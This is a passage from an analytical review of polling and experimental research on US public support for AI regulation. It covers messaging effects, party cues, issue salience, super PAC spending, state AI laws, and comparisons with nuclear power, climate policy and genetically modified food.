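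Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction and more about harms like these. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than messages about extinction, and report that tests with 1,063 people support this. They work for campaign and communications organisations, so they have a practical interest in finding effective messages.

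More concern needn't mean more support for a ban, though. Someone worried about losing a job to AI might want retraining, which would be of little use to someone worried about extinction. Some survey evidence links fear about jobs to restrictive preferences. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the US and Canada. Those who saw AI as an economic threat preferred measures to delay or stop job losses, which might include bans on some automated systems, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt. An experiment that compared extinction and job-loss messages, and asked separately about bans, testing and retraining, would show which policies each message builds support for.

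Good news about AI can lower support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 people in the US. Some participants read about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. Reading about the benefits made people more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI.

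The affect heuristic predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that AI's energy use is itself a reason to regulate it, so people who come to think that AI helps the environment have one less reason to support regulation. A message about a benefit unrelated to any proposed rule, such as better translation, would be a better test of the affect heuristic.

### Arguments about the cost of regulation

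In the poll that used the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% favoured mandatory testing of AI that makes important decisions about people. Before answering, respondents judged five arguments for testing and five against. The Program had experts from each side review the arguments to make sure they were the strongest in use.

The table shows how many people found each argument against testing very or somewhat convincing.

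| Argument against mandatory testing | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would slow innovation, and companies would pass the cost on to consumers | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| Industry can test its own products faster than government | 64% | 60% | 69% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 62% | 60% | 66% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 59% | 54% | 66% |
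| Officials could build their own political bias into the tests | 69% | 69% | 73% |

Although 60% of respondents found the argument about cost convincing, only 20% opposed testing in the end. At least 39% of the sample must therefore have found the argument convincing and still supported testing. They probably thought the benefits were worth the cost, since an average of 82% of respondents found the arguments in favour convincing, compared with 63% for the arguments against. About twice as many people called the arguments in favour "very convincing".

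Republicans were more likely than Democrats to find each argument against testing convincing, yet 84% of Republicans favoured testing, compared with 81% of Democrats. Evidently, people can find an argument convincing without accepting its conclusion. Overall, 79% of respondents favoured testing, but only 70% rated it above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10, so at least 9% favoured it while rating it no higher than that.

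Everyone read the same arguments in the same order, so this isn't a randomised experiment. Without a group that skipped the arguments, there is no way to know whether support would otherwise have been 70% or 90%. The argument about consumer prices also didn't include an amount, and "Companies would pass on the cost" is much less off-putting than a specific increase in someone's phone bill.

Losing ground to China may be a more persuasive objection, at least to stricter measures. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. When Quinnipiac asked about pace without mentioning other countries, 77% wanted companies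 to slow down or stop.

China may not explain the difference, because the polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer options. The Fox News poll is evidence against that explanation, since eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the US ahead. Perhaps people worry more about falling behind than about giving up a chance to stay ahead. A pollster could easily test this by adding the sentence about falling behind to the question for a random half of the sample. The seven-country conjoint experiment randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, but it included no information about what a country would lose by choosing safety.

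### Attaching a party to the message

Jungherr and colleagues came closest to testing a party cue, meaning information about where a party or its leader stands. In a second experiment in June 2024, they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, others read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing.

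Democrats became more supportive of halting AI whichever party the text blamed, and both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to see a violation of campaign norms when it accused their own party. These results suggest that partisans were not simply defending their own side. However, neither partisans nor independents lowered their opinion of the accused party substantially.

In this experiment, the party label identified who had misused AI. The results show that misuse by one's own party can still raise support for strict regulation, but not whether a party's endorsement of regulation would do the same. A Democrat who reads that Democrats made deepfakes hasn't learned what Democratic leaders think about banning powerful AI.

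In the control groups in June 2024, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats wanted to halt powerful AI. Two years later, in the AI Policy Institute poll, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a temporary ban over no regulation. The questions and samples differ, and Jungherr and colleagues didn't try to make their samples representative, but Democrats seem to have overtaken Republicans in support for strict regulation, much as they did in worry about AI. Trump's return to office may partly explain this. An experiment that told some Republicans about his position could test whether it influences them now, but not whether it caused the earlier change.

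Toscano and Stone studied the reverse question, whether a candidate's position on AI changes how people feel about the candidate. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They chose the party and policy at random. Respondents said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

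Harris voters and Trump voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best, his voters turned against Republican candidates who supported limiting state laws, known as preemption, although Trump had recently signed an executive order with a similar aim. In the states where he did worst, his voters favoured such candidates.

This is some evidence that Trump voters don't simply adopt the president's position, but the respondents weren't told that the position was his, and many may not have known. Splitting the sample by candidate's party, position, type of state and respondent's politics also leaves only about 170 people per group on average, with a margin of error of around 12 points. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing a large difference between Republicans in the six states they focused on and Republicans elsewhere. The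 contrast between red and blue states needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The sponsor matters here as well, because the Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against preemption before it ran the survey. Its summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, says these voters "will oppose Republican candidates at the ballot box", but Toscano and Stone themselves warn readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their vote. Their claim that no pro-AI position wins votes also conflicts with their result for Republicans in blue states.

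The same survey compared statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. Among all voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with three statements in favour of AI: 38% agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman on scientific progress, 35% with Trump's AI adviser David Sacks on cutting red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation.

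Removing the names made sense for comparing the content, but without them the test can't show whether Trump voters would agree more with Sacks if they knew who he worked for. Showing the names to a random half of the sample would have tested the effect of endorsements. Agreeing with the Pope's statement also commits a person to very little, since they could agree with it and still oppose every AI law.

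One registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, deals directly with identity. Siyu Wang of Villanova University planned to recruit 600 to 800 people between August and November 2026. Participants first say what they expect from AI. One group then reflects on its economic identity, another on its cultural identity, and a third does neither. Everyone divides $100 between four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems, and answers questions about policy on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Wang has not posted any results.

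The trial could show whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as, say, workers instead of members of a cultural group. It won't show whether they follow a party, because it includes no endorsements, and none of its policy questions is about banning AI. It may also be too small, because with 800 people it has a good chance of detecting differences in how identity groups respond only if they are at least about half a standard deviation. That is more than twice the effect of the deception text on support for a halt, so a null result would not rule out politically important effects.

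### How long the effects last

None of these experiments measured whether people still held their new opinions a week or a month later. Hoes and Gilardi excluded earlier participants from each new study, which kept the samples independent but meant that nobody answered twice.

The effect of a single text might disappear by the following week, especially once people hear arguments on the other side. Jungherr and colleagues, however, argue that a study using a short description may underestimate the effect of repeated, emotional coverage and conversations with friends. Both could be true, since the effect of one story could fade quickly while a year of similar stories has a lasting effect.

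Testing whether the effect lasts would be expensive because it would take a large sample. If half of the nine-point rise in support for a halt remained after a month, researchers would need about 1,650 people in each group at the second interview to have a good chance of detecting the remaining 4.5 points. That is more than three times as many as Jungherr and colleagues had in each group at the first. Researchers would also have to recruit extra people at the start, because some would not return.

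## Whether public support lasts and keeps laws in place

An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether people will still support an AI law years after it passes, which depends on how stable their opinions are. Whether the law lasts also depends on whether lawmakers respond to those opinions and how hard the law is to repeal. **Policy durability** means that a law stays in force and keeps its substance after the circumstances that produced it have changed.

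Public support for regulation can last without producing a law. In Navigator Research polls, 60% of Americans wanted more AI regulation in December 2025 and 66% did in October 2026. A month later, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A law can also outlast public support, because repealing a law usually takes as many votes as passing one. But a government can stop enforcing a law without repealing it.

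Even a steady national figure can hide opposite changes within the parties, as it has with concern about AI since 2023.

### How much people care

Navigator asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue's share grew as much, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. Many more people picked living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) or health care (41%).

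Salience tripled while support for regulation rose by six points, so most of the change in 2026 was probably in how much people cared about the issue rather than in what they wanted.

In other polls, AI seems either trivial or decisive, depending on the question. It came last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). After the November midterms, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI drove 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor.

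These results are compatible, because a voter can call any number of issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The categories also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters mainly fear that data centres will raise electricity prices, so some of their anger about data centres may show up in polls as concern about the cost of living.

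### Why a large majority can lose

A small rise in the salience of AI regulation can matter more to a legislator than a large rise in support for it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and, as in Navigator's poll, 66% want more AI regulation and 12% want less. Suppose also that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over the issue (the 1% and 10% are invented). A legislator who backs regulation then gains 660 votes and loses 1,200. If the share of supporters who would change their vote rose to 2%, the legislator would gain 1,320 votes and come out ahead.

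Opponents also find it easier to organise than supporters do. A rule that makes AI slightly safer for everyone gives each person little reason to campaign for it, while a company that stands to lose a billion dollars is likely to hire lobbyists. Those lobbyists can work on the details of a bill, which few voters follow.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and lost his race for Congress. They disagree about regulation, so there are concentrated interests on both sides. Leading the Future has money from OpenAI's president and investors, while Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, supports tighter rules.

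AI super PAC spending was much less successful in the general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

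Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favouring rapid AI adoption. This is weak evidence that voters punished the industry, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere. It would support that claim only if such records were less common among the Republicans who won, and the article doesn't give the share of winners who had them.

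### How an issue becomes partisan

Lawmakers also listen to their parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state legislators handled AI before the parties had settled positions on it. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 in 44 states. They also traced the debates behind four AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022.

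In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that they will be fairly easy to address.

Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Republicans were also 31 points less supportive of building up the government's AI expertise.

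The evidence for disagreement between the parties is stronger than the evidence for agreement. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for a difference between the parties is up to 18 points. The true gap on social and ethical risks could be about 20 points, rather than the six points observed.

The study identifies four **partisan triggers**, which can turn a new issue into a party dispute:

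- **How people define the problem.** An Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias, so the sponsors settled for making the software open to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.
- **Which policy tool they propose.** In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.
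- **Who takes part.** A 2021 Colorado bill on insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote.
- **Which policy field the issue lands in.** A Colorado bill the next year restricted facial recognition in both schools and policing, and won some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues think that including schools helped to keep it out of the usual fight over crime.

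They call the last tactic "subsystem shopping", where a subsystem is the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with one field. They also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans may accept a mild rule to prevent a stricter one, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards the stricter one.

Four cases can't show which trigger matters most, especially as several triggers usually changed together. The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law but won more Republican votes. It halted new purchases by police and schools, while the insurance law required only self-testing and reporting. Six academics testified for the facial recognition law and the companies opposing it were poorly organised, so the participants may have mattered more than the policy tool. The study also includes only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that failed because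 of a party dispute.

### The triggers in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. According to Eichen and colleagues, states that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding, and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan. The vote didn't commit any senator to a particular rule, and it doesn't show that senators agreed on AI. Some could have voted to remove the moratorium because they thought AI was dangerous, and others because they thought Washington shouldn't tell states what to do.

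Even after the agreement, Republicans in Congress were trying again by November 2025 to override state laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by a Democrat and a Republican, which a safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

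ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

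All three laws are soft regulation, the kind that Jacobson and colleagues found easiest for both parties to accept. They also treat the problem as one of safety, not bias. But Democrats control all three legislatures, so the laws' passage is weak evidence about Republican support. Their survival depends partly on Congress, which could override a state law even if it remains popular in that state.

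Colorado had repealed its best-known AI law by July 2026. The law banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring certain people. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration still singled out the law when proposing action against state laws. That fits the finding that bias divides the parties. But party can't fully explain the repeal, because Democrats governed Colorado both when it passed the law in 2024 and when it repealed it. Pressure from companies is a more likely reason.

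The industry is also better organised than it was in 2022, when only one AI company testified against Colorado's facial recognition bill. Jacobson and colleagues expected developers' lobbying to become more coordinated, and the super PACs suggest it has.

Data centres show how much the policy field matters. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limiting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. They approved 27 restrictive or critical measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured development. A Stanford law professor quoted by Mills saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area.

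In Congress, however, data centres divide the parties more than any other AI issue. Newsweek scored members from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Local debates about data centres concern land, water and electricity bills, while the national debate also involves economic growth and competition with China, on which the parties differ more.

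The ballots are poor evidence of how the whole country would vote, because such votes are held in towns where opponents have already organised. Three of the measures are moratoriums that expire after six months, and two aren't binding.

AI hasn't become a party issue in the way climate change has, but a successful Democratic campaign on AI safety could make it one. Some Democrats now want their party to lead on AI safety. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), the Colorado senator named it as one of three priorities on which Democrats have two years to prove themselves. He also suggested considering a strict measure, a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, instead promised bipartisan bills and a bipartisan committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority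 Leader* (Giella, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were jointly pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in September.

### Nuclear power after accidents

Public opinion on AI has a short history, so older technologies are the best guide to how it might develop. Nuclear power, another technology that people dread, is the obvious comparison. US opposition to new reactors rose after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and again after Chernobyl in 1986.

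The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had less effect in the United States. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. Support fell to 44% by 2016 without another accident on that scale, then recovered to 61% by 2025. Energy prices may explain these later changes better than fear does.

In June 2011, months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then the phase-out had lost public support. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59% of Germans thought it was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

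Sweden abandoned its plan to phase out nuclear power. After a referendum in 1980, parliament planned to close all reactors by 2010. In 2010, it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. A distant deadline gives opponents time to change a policy before it takes full effect.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI fails in two ways. A closed reactor is very expensive to reopen, so a few years of public fear can keep it closed permanently, but a company could restart a paused AI project within days. Many people also use AI every day and would notice losing it, whereas they don't use reactors directly.

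### Climate change as the parties divided

In 1997, about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

US climate policy began to change with the presidency. The country joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Presidents made these changes without Congress, but statutes are harder to reverse. The Clean Air Act passed almost unanimously in 1970, long before the parties divided over climate change, and is still in force. Still, a law can be partly weakened without being repealed. In 2025, the Trump administration moved to stop using the act to regulate greenhouse gases.

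This suggests that supporters of AI regulation should pass laws while both parties still agree, though AI may not divide the parties as climate policy did. Coal and oil companies are important employers in many Republican states, while the leading AI developers are based mostly in California, so Republicans have less local reason to defend AI companies. Climate policy also involves changes to how voters heat their homes and travel, whereas the AI laws passed so far require almost nothing of ordinary users.

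### Genetically modified food in Europe

European opposition to genetically modified food was widespread and lasted for years. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, 62% of people were worried about modified ingredients in 2005 and 66% in 2010.

By 2019 genetically modified food seemed less pressing. When respondents picked the food issues that concerned them most, 27% chose genetically modified ingredients, far fewer than chose antibiotics or pesticides. Part of the fall is due to a change in the question, which let people pick only a few issues.

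The restrictions stayed in place anyway. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015, it has let member states ban crops it has approved, and more than half have done so. But in December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

The EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops lasted partly because nobody may sell such a crop there without approval, so political deadlock kept them off the market. In the US, companies can release AI models unless a law stops them, so deadlock allows releases to continue. Shoppers also saw little benefit from modified food and could easily buy something else. AI offers its users more benefit, and people who avoid it can still lose their jobs to it.

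### What follows if support depends on risk, party or trust

**Perceived AI risk** is the best predictor of support for bans, so support should rise after accidents and fall in years without them. A ban that prevented accidents might therefore lose support, as people stopped seeing the danger and came to think the ban was unnecessary.

However, general concern about AI has stayed within two points in the Pew Research Center's surveys since 2023, despite constant news about the technology. The Fukushima accident didn't change American opinion of nuclear power much either. Events may mostly change how much people care about an issue, which would fit Navigator's finding that salience tripled while support for regulation rose only slightly. A later drop in attention could still weaken a law, because companies can then push for repeal.

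Soft regulation probably depends less on fear than a ban does. Airline passengers rarely expect to crash, but few want to abolish safety inspections. A ban hurts its opponents more and takes something away from users, so it depends on people continuing to believe in the danger.

If support depended on **political identity**, it should be steady within each party, but laws would be at risk whenever the other party won. Control can change quickly. The 2026 midterms gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and Bonatesta reports that they also won majorities in at least eleven state legislative chambers where they hadn't had one. But a new majority may not change the law, since Trump can still veto federal bills and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

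Party affiliation hasn't kept opinion on AI steady so far, which weakens this inference. Democrats and Republicans switched places as the party more concerned about AI within about three years, and Republican support for testing rose while a Republican White House was arguing against regulation. Party affiliation would keep opinion steady only if party leaders took clear and lasting positions.

Support that depends on **institutional trust** should vary with who regulates. Since 2024, confidence in the government to regulate AI has fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans. A regulator independent of the president might avoid such swings. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation were each chosen by 21%, and 17% of people trusted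 none.

But "independent experts" may be popular because nobody has appointed them yet. If a president chose them and they blocked a product, people might judge them much as they judge the government. In most surveys, trust in government is only weakly related to support for regulation, so even large swings in trust might have little effect on that support. They could have more effect on whether people accept a particular regulator's decisions.

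The other predictors are less useful for judging whether support will last. General wariness of technology is probably a fairly stable trait, which would keep support steady, but there is little evidence that it predicts support for bans after controlling for perceived AI risk. Beliefs about AI sentience could change quickly as chatbots become more lifelike, and might then create support for laws that protect AI without increasing support for banning it.

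### Laws that create their own defenders

Public opinion affects laws, but laws also affect opinion and interest groups, an effect political scientists call **policy feedback**. A law can give people benefits they don't want to lose, or lead companies to make investments that pay off only if the law stays.

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, passed in 2010 without any Republican votes. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017 but failed to repeal it, and the law became more popular during the attempt. By then, millions of people had insurance through it.

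AI laws could gain defenders in a similar way. Illinois' audit requirement will create business that auditors would lose if the state repealed the law. Hickenlooper wants federal policy to support outside evaluators, which would have the same effect nationally. Developers that have paid to meet a standard may also want their competitors to meet it. Jacobson and colleagues found a related case in Idaho, where the bail industry supported the law on risk-assessment software because the software threatened its business.

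Benefits don't always protect a law, though. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts. A group of House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the subsidies, but Congress cut many of the subsidies short in July 2025, in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. The subsidies had been in place for only three years, and many voters may not have known they benefited.

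Feedback probably works differently for bans. People who avoid a disaster because of a ban can't tell that they did, so few people feel grateful for it. But a ban can stop its opponents from growing stronger. Because Europe grows few genetically modified crops, few European farmers depend on them and would lobby for looser rules.

A ban on smarter-than-human AI would have only part of this advantage. The companies trying to build such AI already exist and earn money from other products, so they could keep lobbying against the ban for years. If other countries allowed such systems, the companies could cite each new foreign product as another argument for repeal.
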